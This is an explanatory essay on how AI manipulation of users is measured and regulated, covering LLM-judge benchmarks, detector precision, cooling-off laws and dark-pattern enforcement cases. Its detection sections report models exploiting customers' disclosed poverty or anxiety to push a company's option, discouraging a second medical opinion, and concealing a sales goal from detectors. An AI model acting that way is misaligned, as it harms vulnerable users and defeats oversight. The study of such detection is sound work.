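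An AI judge can agree with people on most replies and still be a poor judge. Gemini agreed with people on 89% of replies for sycophancy, but its kappa was only 0.27. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). When a label is rare, two readers who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Chance agreement here was about 85%, so Gemini's agreement was only about 4 percentage points higher than chance.

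These rates also don't reflect ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues chose prompts that invite bad behaviour. In one, a user tells the chatbot that it seems friendly and asks it to talk every day. Llama 3 70B answered that it would be delighted. This reply may encourage an unhealthy attachment, but the user had asked to talk every day and could leave whenever they liked.

None of DarkBench's six categories directly measures a constraint on a decision. User retention comes closest because it concerns pressure to stay in the chat, but its label is based on friendship, not on whether leaving gets harder. Kran and colleagues say that DarkBench doesn't cover fake urgency, fake scarcity, confirmshaming, forced action or services that are hard to cancel. They reasoned that language models rarely set time limits and that cancellation belongs to the surrounding app. This reasoning is sensible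 for a general chatbot, but less convincing for an assistant that sells funds or a companion that tries to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

The models in DarkBench date from mid-2024 or earlier, so its rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. Later benchmarks use different categories, so their results can't be compared directly with DarkBench's. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with expert labels. Yue and colleagues tested newer models for manipulation strategies that include false urgency. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each had an average manipulation score above 30 out of 150. The other nine models, including GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower.

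Yue and colleagues' judge is a less certain guide to how much manipulation each model used. After the researchers adjusted for how generously each person scored, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.459, which means the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's. The researchers also told the judge not to give a zero lightly and let it read the models' private reasoning, which no user would see.

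### Detection from the conversation alone

An outside auditor usually can't see an assistant's instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether the conversation alone is enough to find manipulation. They asked 15 models to advise customers in up to 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other.

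In one example, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

The researchers paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite. For example, they paired a customer who was short of money with one who said money was not an issue. This let them separate ordinary sales pressure from the targeting of vulnerable people. Suppose a sales goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's finances as leverage from 5% to 30% for customers short of money, and from 5% to 20% for the others. The increases are 25 and 15 percentage points, so the targeting effect is the difference, 10 percentage points.

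Among the nine open-source models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious customers. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these groups. But GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a model can have a sales goal and rarely act on it.

Two LLM judges labelled a reply as exploitative if it used what the customer had disclosed as a reason to take the option, decide now or stop asking others. Pressure to decide now or stop asking others is close to the structural test's constraints on time and outside checks. In one reply, the assistant talks a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery. The label would miss the savings example, though, because the user never disclosed a weakness for the assistant to exploit.

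Jiang and colleagues then tested whether other models could distinguish exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Small models without special training were right 52% to 53% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash were right about 62% of the time. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message.

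These detectors may have learned the labelling judges' habits as well as how to recognise exploitation. However, two people also labelled 300 replies, and when they agreed with each other, the judges' labels matched theirs 96% of the time. Larger models might also do better without training than the ones tested here.

The trained detectors missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable. Among replies from open-source models, the best detector missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative ones sent to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those sent to the matched customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathy and exploitation share many words. For example, "I know money is tight" could introduce either a cheaper option or a sales pitch.

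It was also hard to tell whether the company had set a sales goal. When the model was instructed to hide its goal, detectors trained on open sales talk did only slightly better than chance, though they could still recognise exploitation. Training on a mix of styles helped considerably. Since the instructions behind a reply may be impossible to infer, it is more practical to judge the reply by what it does to the customer.

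### Relying on users to notice

A company could instead wait for users to report manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use five of DarkBench's six categories at set points. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

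Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted ones. Without a warning, they went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when a separate program warned them as it detected dark patterns, although they didn't flag more messages. Requiring them to write a response to the warning before continuing gave no clear benefit.

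User reports are therefore likely to miss most manipulation, while an automatic warning may help people who wouldn't have noticed it themselves. But the experiment was a favourable setting for warnings, because 10 of the chatbot's 28 scripted turns were manipulative. Manipulation is probably much rarer in ordinary use, so most warnings there could be false.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. These figures are illustrative, but the rate is plausible. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's figures on disempowerment, conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs were about as rare, though that is a different problem from manipulation.

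Among 100,000 conversations, 100 would be manipulative, and the judge would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,998. About 4% of the 2,078 flags would be correct. If a person took five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 173 hours.

The table shows what happens to the same judge if one figure changes.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
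|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 37% of conversations are manipulative | 29,600 | 1,260 | 96% |

Catching every manipulative conversation would barely improve precision, because nearly all the errors are harmless conversations flagged as manipulative. Avoiding these false alarms helps far more, as does looking where manipulation is common. The 37% in the last row is roughly the average rate De Freitas and colleagues found in replies to goodbyes on five companion apps. A regulator with a mediocre judge and a small staff should start with such replies instead of sampling from all chatbot conversations in the country.

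Low precision also distorts the count. The judge would flag 2.1% of conversations when only 0.1% were manipulative, so reporting the raw figure would overstate the problem about twentyfold. Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

With 2.078% flagged and a false alarm rate of 2%, the correction gives 0.078 ÷ 78, or 0.1%. But when manipulation is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the false alarm rate is 2.1% and the researchers assume 2%, they would estimate about 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. To measure a problem this rare, they would need to check the judge on many thousands of harmless conversations. Akbulut and colleagues' 499 labelled responses are too few for that, though they are more useful for measuring a rate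 of 8.8% or 30.3%.

A second judge could check the first one's flags. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 62% of the conversations that both flagged would be manipulative, but they would both flag only 64 of the 100 manipulative conversations. But two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as treating every mention of a deadline as pressure.

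### What single replies leave out

DarkBench judges one reply at a time, as do Jiang and colleagues. That works for a brand recommendation, but many of the constraints in a structural test appear only over several messages. A harmless "Are you sure?" may become nagging by the sixth time. A test also can't detect a companion chatbot that refuses to let users leave unless the test conversation includes a user saying goodbye.

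In Yue and colleagues' four-turn conversations, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence appeared mainly in the later turns, so a one-turn version would have missed much of both. Four turns are still few compared with months of talking to an AI companion.

A transcript with timestamps would show a reviewer more. Suppose the savings conversation starts at 8 p.m., and at 8:20 the user says they will ring the bank in the morning. A minute later the assistant first mentions the midnight deadline, and 14 minutes after that the user moves the money. Neither interval would prove manipulation, but together they would give the reviewer a reason to ask the company for an explanation.

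A company could also record each time a user says no, and whether the assistant then accepts it, gives new information, or repeats the request. If, across thousands of conversations, the assistant mentioned a deadline in 30% of its messages after a refusal and 5% of its other messages, it would probably be using deadlines to overcome refusals, even if every deadline was real. A judge that makes mistakes could still detect this difference, provided it made them about equally often in both groups of messages.

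Website researchers already do something similar. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a detector that reads event logs as well as text. The detector raises a page's risk score if the same prompt appears more often as the user hesitates, or if a prominent button moves during use.

Outside checks are the hardest to record because they happen elsewhere. A chat log can show that the user planned to ring the bank and how the assistant responded, but not whether they called. A browser extension could record visits to other websites, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment on checking AI answers, but it would miss a phone call or a talk with a friend. It would also collect a lot of private information, so it suits a study with paid volunteers better than routine monitoring. A company could instead ask a small sample of ordinary users a few days later whether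 they had spoken to anyone before deciding, and whether they would make the same choice again.

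## Cooling-off periods and other imposed delays

A cooling-off period is a legally fixed time after an agreement during which a person may cancel without giving a reason. It avoids the need to decide whether a conversation was manipulative, which is slow and error-prone. Someone who bought a $3,000 vacuum cleaner because the salesman wouldn't leave the house has the same right to cancel as someone who bought it happily and then found it cheaper elsewhere.

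A cooling-off law lets the pressured decision happen and gives the buyer time to undo it, so the sale stands if the buyer forgets to cancel or feels too embarrassed to. A delay before the act postpones the sale instead. If the buyer has to come back after the wait to complete the purchase, forgetting means there is no sale. Such a delay can also protect people from doing things they can't undo.

In 1968, the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before taking a borrower's home as security. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills instead gave borrowers three days to cancel afterwards. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) found that the committee's report gave no reason for the change.

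### The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule

American cooling-off laws copied a 1964 English law on hire purchase, a form of buying in instalments. Michigan passed one in 1965, and other states followed. The laws mainly targeted door-to-door salesmen, whom customers could not escape by walking out as they could in a shop. One man told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that he had refused a magazine subscription twice. Each time, the salesman restarted his pitch, so the man agreed to subscribe to get him out of the house.

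The FTC issued its Cooling-Off Rule on October 26, 1972, and it took effect on June 7, 1974. The rule gives the buyer until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995), the seller must tell the buyer about this right orally and in writing, and supply two copies of a cancellation form. If the buyer cancels, the seller has 10 business days to refund the money and return anything the buyer traded in.

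The rule covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, including visits the buyer invited. It also covers sales of $130 or more at temporary locations such as hotel rooms, restaurants and fairgrounds. A leaflet from the FTC (2019) lists sales that the rule does not cover, including those that:

- take place entirely online, by mail or by telephone
- follow earlier negotiations at the seller's permanent shop
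- meet an emergency
- are for repairs the buyer asked for

Other exemptions cover real estate, insurance, securities sold by registered brokers, vehicles sold at temporary sites by dealers that also have a permanent location, and crafts sold at fairs.

The rule therefore depends on where the sale happens, which is much easier to establish than whether anyone applied pressure. But depending on location also makes the rule a poor fit for AI systems. The user in the savings example has no right to cancel under it because the whole transaction took place online.

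### The European right of withdrawal

The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make remotely, such as online, or away from the trader's premises. The period starts when the parties make the contract if it is for services, and when the goods arrive if it is for goods, so the buyer can look at them before deciding. Member states may extend the period to 30 days for sales made during an uninvited home visit, where pressure is more likely.

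If a trader does not tell the consumer about this right, the period for using it lasts up to 12 months longer, or until 14 days after the trader explains the right, if that comes first. The FTC rule has no such extension. Extending the period gives traders less reason to withhold the information, but it does not help a consumer who never hears of the right.

The exceptions include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly and services the trader has fully performed with the consumer's agreement. Investments whose price moves with the market are also excluded, since otherwise a buyer could wait 14 days and cancel only if the price fell. This exception probably covers the fund in the savings example.

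Consumers also found the right awkward to use, often having to search for forms, write emails or work through complicated support pages, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. A 2023 directive therefore requires traders who sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function, often called a withdrawal button, wherever the right exists. It must be easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer uses it to identify the contract and confirm the withdrawal, and the trader sends an acknowledgement with the date and time. Taylor Wessing's *Withdrawal button as compliance risk for EU and non-EU businesses* (2026) notes that one aim is to counter dark patterns that obstruct withdrawal. The requirement applies the symmetry principle to cancellation.

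The obligation took effect on June 19, 2026, but member states first had to write it into their own law. France and Germany had done so by then. Belgium had not as of June 1, according to Chambers' *The withdraw here button now a legal obligation for webshops* (2026). K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), published on July 8, describes the rule as effective through national laws in every member state, which may not have been true of Belgium.

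Chambers advised Belgian traders to comply anyway. This advice is prudent, but a consumer might struggle to enforce the rule without a national law. In 1989, Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English course near Milan's central station and tried to cancel a few days later. An EU directive gave her that right, but Italy had not yet written it into national law. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that she could not enforce the directive itself against the company.

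### How often buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period. Two hundred, mostly home improvement contractors, agreed to answer questions, and 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Those 155 had given at least 162,546 notices in total.

Of these businesses, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that at least 10% of their buyers cancelled. The table compares businesses that gave only written notice with those that also mentioned the right aloud.

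| Businesses' answer | Written notice only | Written and spoken notice |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers never cancel | 53% | 27% |
| Buyers never cancel, or fewer than 1% do | 80% | 57% |

The difference was statistically significant. Sovern suggests that many people don't read the written notice, and that hearing about the right from the seller may make cancelling seem acceptable. One business that didn't mention the right said that doing so might "psychologically" induce a cancellation. However, the businesses chose whether to mention the right, and those that did may also have been more relaxed about cancellations in other ways, so mentioning it may not explain the whole difference.

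The survey has other weaknesses. Nearly nine in ten businesses declined to take part, and Sovern thinks the pushiest sellers may be among them. Those that answered estimated from memory. Door-to-door selling had also become so rare that he could not survey businesses that sold only door to door.

Older studies also found that buyers rarely cancelled. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC, nobody reported using the cooling-off rule to cancel a purchase, although most of those who had bought from a direct seller said they knew about it. A survey of direct-selling companies in the same year found that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. These low figures don't prove that the rule failed, since 78.3% of the buyers in the consumer survey were very satisfied with their purchases.

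### Why so few people cancel

Some buyers don't know they can cancel, and others can't judge what they have bought before the three-day cancellation period ends. A person can reconsider the price of an encyclopedia in three days, but can't find out whether the children will use it. In the 1981 consumer survey, 81.8% of buyers received the item after the period had ended, often because sellers hold back delivery until the right to cancel expires.

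Ownership also changes how people value things. In one experiment that Sovern cites, researchers gave some people a mug and others a candy bar, then offered each person a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had. Cancelling a purchase may feel like losing it, even if it has not arrived. People also tend to stick with existing arrangements and to look for reasons to think they chose well.

Embarrassment may matter too. Among the few dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey, 27% of those who explained why they did nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. The group was too small for the percentage to mean much, but the answer shows that buyers can still feel pressure after the salesperson leaves.

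A right to cancel can help the seller. People overestimate how likely they are to cancel, so a buyer with doubts may sign because the decision seems reversible, then never reverse it. In Sovern's survey, 31% of businesses that answered the question thought the right made people more willing to buy, while 58% thought it didn't. An assistant could use the right in the same way by telling a user, "You can always cancel within 14 days." The statement is true and useful, but it may also lead the user to skip research they would otherwise have done.

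More optimistically, few people may cancel because the threat of cancellation has made sellers behave better. Sovern doubts this because sellers have little reason to fear something that rarely happens. Suppose a polite salesman sells to 10 of every 100 households, while a pushy one sells to 15. If 2% of the pushy salesman's customers cancel, he loses 0.3 sales and keeps 14.7. If he loses only the sale when a customer cancels, a third of his customers would have to cancel before he did no better than the polite salesman.

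More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about the cost of cooling-off periods said the right had cost them little or nothing. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), he accepted that these periods might do little good but also cost little. But he had warned in the earlier article that an ineffective protection can do harm if legislators assume they have solved the problem.

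One alternative is to cancel the sale unless the buyer confirms it. A witness at the FTC's 1971 hearings supported this for door-to-door sales, which would become final only if the buyer later sent a notice of approval. Inertia would then protect the buyer instead of the seller. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, found that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was better for them. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. This kind of confirmation comes some time after the choice, unlike the box in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, which appeared immediately after it and had no clear effect.

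### Enforcing the FTC rule

It is hard to count exactly how often the FTC enforces the rule, because a violation can be one claim in a case mainly about deception. Known cases seem few for a rule more than fifty years old. Two cases that began 23 years apart had very different consequences.

In 1999, the government sued Vernon Sanders, who sold photography packages for $1,200 to $2,500, often to low-ranking members of the military. The FTC said that he offered people a free gift for agreeing to a home visit that turned out to be a long sales pitch. It alleged that he refused valid cancellations, misled buyers about their right to cancel and failed to tell them about that right aloud. In a settlement, he agreed to cancel the contracts of customers who had properly tried to cancel, or whom he had misled when they tried. The FTC announced no fine.

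The second case concerned companies that charged people thousands of dollars to get them out of timeshares, which are shared holiday properties with yearly fees. The Department of Justice's *United States of America and State of Wisconsin v. Consumer Law Protection* (2022) accused the companies of luring mostly older people to sales presentations in hotels and restaurants. In March 2026, the court ruled against Christopher Carroll, who ran the companies and was the last remaining defendant. The FTC (2026) announced that the court had ordered him to pay $95 million to consumers and a $45 million civil penalty.

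The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) treated the cooling-off violations separately from the pressure. It was enough for the cooling-off violations that the companies gave customers no cancellation forms and did not tell them about their right to cancel. The companies also used 3,662 contracts that expressly prohibited cancellation. When employees warned Carroll that the contracts broke the law, he refused to change them.

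For the second, the court found that the companies had used unfair practices. Some presentations lasted hours. Salespeople stopped some married couples from discussing the offer privately, and told customers to sign on the spot or lose the chance. Customers could not take the agreement home to read. These tactics restricted customers' time and access to advice, much as the officials' tactics did in *Odorizzi*.

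The ruling is weaker evidence that a company can lose a case over pressure alone. The companies also lied extensively, and invented an organisation to vouch for them, and they got only 19% of their customers out of their timeshares. Carroll had refused to answer questions under oath, so the judge disregarded his later written denials, and the evidence of pressure went largely unchallenged.

The Cooling-Off Rule also matters because breaking it can lead to a fine. Under the FTC Act, courts can impose civil penalties for knowingly breaking an FTC rule, but not for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices. It is also much easier to prove that a seller left out a form than that it manipulated a customer. But the customers may still recover little. They had paid about $95 million, only 0.1% of them had received refunds, and Carroll had drawn about $2.4 million from the companies.

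### Delays before a payment

British banks normally have to deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer brought about the payment through fraud or dishonesty, and it must need the time to investigate. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay and the information it needs, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

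A bank therefore has to suspect fraud before it can hold a payment, whereas a cooling-off period requires no suspicion. Holds spare most customers any delay, but the bank can easily miss a fraud if the payment looks ordinary. Fraudsters also coach people to say they are paying a builder or helping a relative. A few extra days help most if the bank uses them to speak to the customer, or if the customer speaks to someone other than the fraudster.

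Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 1, 2025, allows the police to order banks to restrict a person's transactions. The police can do this if they reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer, and attempts to persuade the person not to have failed. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The person can still ask for money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

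The Singaporean law protects people who are so convinced by a scammer that they ignore every warning. A cooling-off period would not help them, because they don't want to cancel and the scammer would not refund them anyway. But the police may be wrong, and a person who has done nothing illegal may lose control of their money for months. In *Etridge*, by contrast, the solicitor could normally only advise the wife, who still made the final decision. Overriding someone's decision needs stronger evidence than asking them to wait a day.

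Even short waits can make people angry. A 1974 law required American home buyers to wait at least 12 days after receiving certain information before completing a purchase. Sovern recounts that buyers impatient to move in surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA," the law's initials. Congress later removed the 12-day wait.

### Waiting periods for handguns

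The best-known evidence that a delay can prevent harm comes from handgun sales. Several American states make buyers wait a few days between starting a purchase and collecting the gun. Someone who wants a gun in a moment of anger or despair may no longer want it when the wait ends, and does not have to do anything to cancel.

In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared states before and after they introduced or repealed waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors the researchers took into account. Luca and his colleagues estimated that the 17 jurisdictions with waiting periods were avoiding about 750 gun homicides a year, and that extending the policy to the other states would prevent another 910.

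States choose their own laws, so something else could have caused the fall. The researchers therefore also studied a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a five-day wait on states that lacked one, and again found that gun homicides fell by about 17%.

Other studies support the effect on suicide more clearly than the effect on homicide. Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018), using a shorter period and different methods, found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5% but had no statistically significant effect on homicide. Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook (2000) found that the 1994 law made no detectable difference to homicide overall, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. The effect of the wait is hard to isolate because the law introduced background checks in many states at the same time, and because violent crime was falling across the country in the 1990s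 for reasons that may have varied between states.

The evidence is stronger for suicide, probably because a suicidal crisis may pass within days, whereas someone planning a murder can wait. These studies suggest that a delay of a few days can matter a great deal when an impulse is temporary and the act is irreversible. They do not show that delays counter manipulation, because usually nobody was pressuring the buyers.

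### Delaying what an AI system presses for

The suitable kind of delay for an AI system would depend on the action the system is pressing the user to take. The table compares a right to undo an action with a required wait before it.

| Pressed action | Undoing it afterwards | Waiting beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Works if the recipient is honest and can refund the money | Gives time for advice, but may miss a real deadline |
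| Disclosure | Can limit further use, but not make anyone forget | Keeps the information private until the user confirms |
| Staying in the chat | Cannot give back the time | Works if the pause applies to the system and lets the user leave |

The user could approve the $20,000 transfer at 9 p.m., and the app could ask again the next afternoon before sending it. If the user did not reply, the money would stay in the bank. Even a week's delay would cost the user only about $15 if the fund earned four percentage points a year more than the savings account.

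The user would also lose the $40 fee waiver by waiting, unless the company had to honour it for anyone who had applied by midnight. EU mortgage law has a similar rule. Borrowers must get at least seven days to compare offers, and where a country provides that time before the contract, the lender cannot withdraw its offer during it. Under such a rule, an assistant could still mention the midnight deadline but couldn't use it to stop the user from ringing the bank.

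When a user discloses personal information, any cooling-off period should come before the information is sent. Suppose an assistant presses a user to upload medical records so that it can give better advice. Deleting the records later would not help if the company had already passed them to an insurer. The app could instead keep them on the user's phone for a day and send them only if the user confirmed. A day's wait would be excessive for less sensitive information, such as a shoe size, so the wait should depend on how sensitive the information is and who will receive it.

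If a companion tries to keep users talking, the company could have it answer a goodbye with a goodbye and then send nothing for an hour unless the user writes again. The "one more thing" reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept people only briefly, so even a short silence might defeat it. The delay must not apply to leaving. Making users wait three days to cancel a subscription would be obstruction, even if the company called it a cooling-off period.

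### When a delay doesn't help

A cooling-off period is meant to let a customer think or talk to a neighbour after the salesman has left. An assistant on the user's phone can keep praising the decision and answering every doubt throughout a 14-day cooling-off period. A delay would therefore work better if the assistant also stopped raising the subject. It could still answer the user's questions, but would not send reminders or new arguments.

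A delay does not expose a false claim that the user cannot judge. Independent advice, as in *Etridge*, addresses that problem better. Waiting is most useful when the person will have a chance to learn something, for example by asking the bank when it opens in the morning, or when the feeling that drove the decision is likely to fade. In Sin and colleagues' experiment, a two-minute delay reduced the urge to buy after some messages, which is modest evidence that waiting helps in the second case.

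Some delays are dangerous. A person with symptoms of a stroke should not have to wait until tomorrow to confirm that they want an ambulance, and someone escaping a violent partner may need to pay for a hotel tonight. A companion that goes silent after a goodbye should still respond if the user writes back in distress. Delays need an exemption for emergencies, but the FTC's experience shows that sellers can exploit exemptions. Its rule lets a buyer with a genuine emergency give up the right to cancel only by describing the emergency in a signed statement in their own handwriting, not on a pre-printed form. An AI system could likewise ask the user to explain the emergency in their own words, though even that would take too long in a life-threatening emergency.

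## How dark-pattern and AI manipulation rules have been enforced

Authorities can win a case over pressure or obstruction without proving a lie, but they have done so mainly where they could count something, such as clicks or unwanted charges. In cases about deadlines, they have usually shown that the deadline was false. Hardly any public enforcement has dealt with how chatbots talk to users.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

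The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that mattered to their choice. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh.

A practice can be unfair without a false statement. To decide whether consumers could have avoided an injury, a court has to look at something close to the decision structure. But many process harms are excluded because unfairness requires an injury. An assistant that nagged a user for an hour and sold nothing probably wouldn't have caused an injury. The savings example would also be a difficult case, because the user could have waited until morning and lost only the $40 fee waiver.

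In December 2022, the FTC used its authority over unfair practices against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. It said that players could buy an item by pressing a single button, and that some did so by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an outfit. Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and its own employees had raised concerns. The FTC also accused Epic of locking the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC did not need to show that Epic had lied about a price, because Epic had charged people without their consent.

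Congress had made some cases easier in 2010 with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). A company that sells subscriptions online must disclose the important terms clearly before it takes billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The last duty addresses obstruction. In 2022 the internet phone company Vonage agreed to pay $100 million after the FTC accused it of letting customers sign up online but making them phone an agent to cancel.

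### FTC v. Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over its Prime membership. The FTC said a customer could join with one or two clicks, but until April 2023 canceling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad," after Homer's poem about a long war.

The complaint also alleged deception. According to the regulators, Amazon buried details of the cost and automatic renewal during enrolment and labelled its opt-out buttons misleadingly (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

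Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. He also held that two of three executives would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved against the company, because they had known about the problems or been recklessly indifferent to them. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), he rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague.

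Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, in September 2025, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers, up to $51 each, Fortune (2025) reported. Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The law firm Keller and Heckman notes that the civil penalty was only the third the FTC had obtained under ROSCA.

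Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion before a jury could decide whether six clicks was too many to cancel Prime. Before trial, the FTC had won on the point that Amazon asked for payment details before showing the terms, which anyone could check from the checkout screens. Amazon probably would not have paid so much if it had thought the rest of the case was weak, but we can't tell how much of the sum was for obstructing cancellation and how much was for misleading people into joining.

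After complaints from consumer groups, Amazon agreed with the European Commission in 2022 to let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks. The American process took six, and the comparison supports the claim about obstruction because it suggests the extra clicks were unnecessary.

### The US cancellation rule

ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel but does not define "simple". In October 2024 the FTC adopted its "click-to-cancel" rule, which required cancelling a subscription to be at least as easy as signing up. The rule would have made the symmetry principle a national requirement for sellers of subscriptions.

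The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeal court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. As Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains, the court did so because the FTC had not done a legally required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The judges did not say that the rule was too vague or that companies had a right to make cancelling difficult.

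In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the 1973 version of the rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that this version covers only "prenotification" plans, such as a book club that sends the month's title and a bill unless the member declines in time. It doesn't help someone trying to cancel a streaming service.

On March 11, 2026, the FTC restarted the process by asking for public comments on whether to amend the rule. It still has to propose a text, take comments on it and adopt it. In May, Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) described the rule as still at this early stage and counted roughly 30 states that had acted on their own.

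BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026) stresses that the FTC can still bring individual cases under ROSCA. But without a rule that sets requirements for every company in advance, the FTC has to argue in each case about whether a particular process was simple. Amazon's case took more than two years to settle.

### Counting clicks in France and California

Two privacy regulators have won cases by comparing how much effort users needed to accept and to refuse. One is CNIL, the French data protection authority, which fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million at the end of 2021 because their cookie banners let users accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. CNIL reasoned that the extra effort discouraged people from refusing, so those who accepted had not consented freely. It did not have to show that either company had made a false statement. Facebook's banner was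 also confusing, though, because the button for refusing cookies was labeled "Accept Cookies."

The California Privacy Protection Agency reached a similar result against Honda in March 2025. Visitors to Honda's website had to take two steps to turn off advertising cookies but could turn them back on in one by pressing "Allow All." Honda also required more personal details than it needed to process a request not to sell someone's data. Honda agreed to change its process and pay $632,500. Of that, $382,500 was for how it had treated 153 consumers, at $2,500 each.

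A reviewer could have found the unequal choice in Honda's cookie banner in a few minutes. Honda got the banner from an outside supplier, but that was no defence.

In October 2025, the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that Meta appeared to put unnecessary steps in the way of users who wanted to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram.

The number of clicks or screens is limited evidence of how hard it is to leave. A company could reduce six short screens to one long page and make leaving no easier. Someone may also find one click harder than three if they first have to read a paragraph about everything they will lose. The fines in France and California penalized simple imbalances, and neither authority had to decide how much unpleasantness equals one extra click.

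### Countdown timers and pressure selling

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started investigating Emma Sleep, an online mattress retailer, in November 2022 and took it to court in October 2024. On May 22, 2026, the High Court approved a settlement in which the company admitted using misleading countdown timers and false claims about high demand and discounts.

The CMA (2026) announced this as a ruling against "pressure selling tactics," but the evidence was about false timers. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the CMA was concerned that the timers restarted when a shopper refreshed the page or when the time ran out. Mathur and colleagues used the same sign to identify false timers in their study of shopping sites. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), thought the order drew a clear line between legitimate promotional pressure and unlawful manipulation. If so, the line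 is between true and false deadlines, and a shop that really ends its offer at midnight is on the lawful side.

The CMA lost the part of the case about Emma Sleep's advertised "was" and "now" prices. The company had sold only about 1% of its mattresses at the higher price. The CMA wanted it to sell at least one at the higher price for every two at the lower, a ratio that would have been easy to check. On July 30, 2026, the High Court refused to impose the order the CMA had asked for. Norton Rose Fulbright (2026) called the judgment a setback for the regulator.

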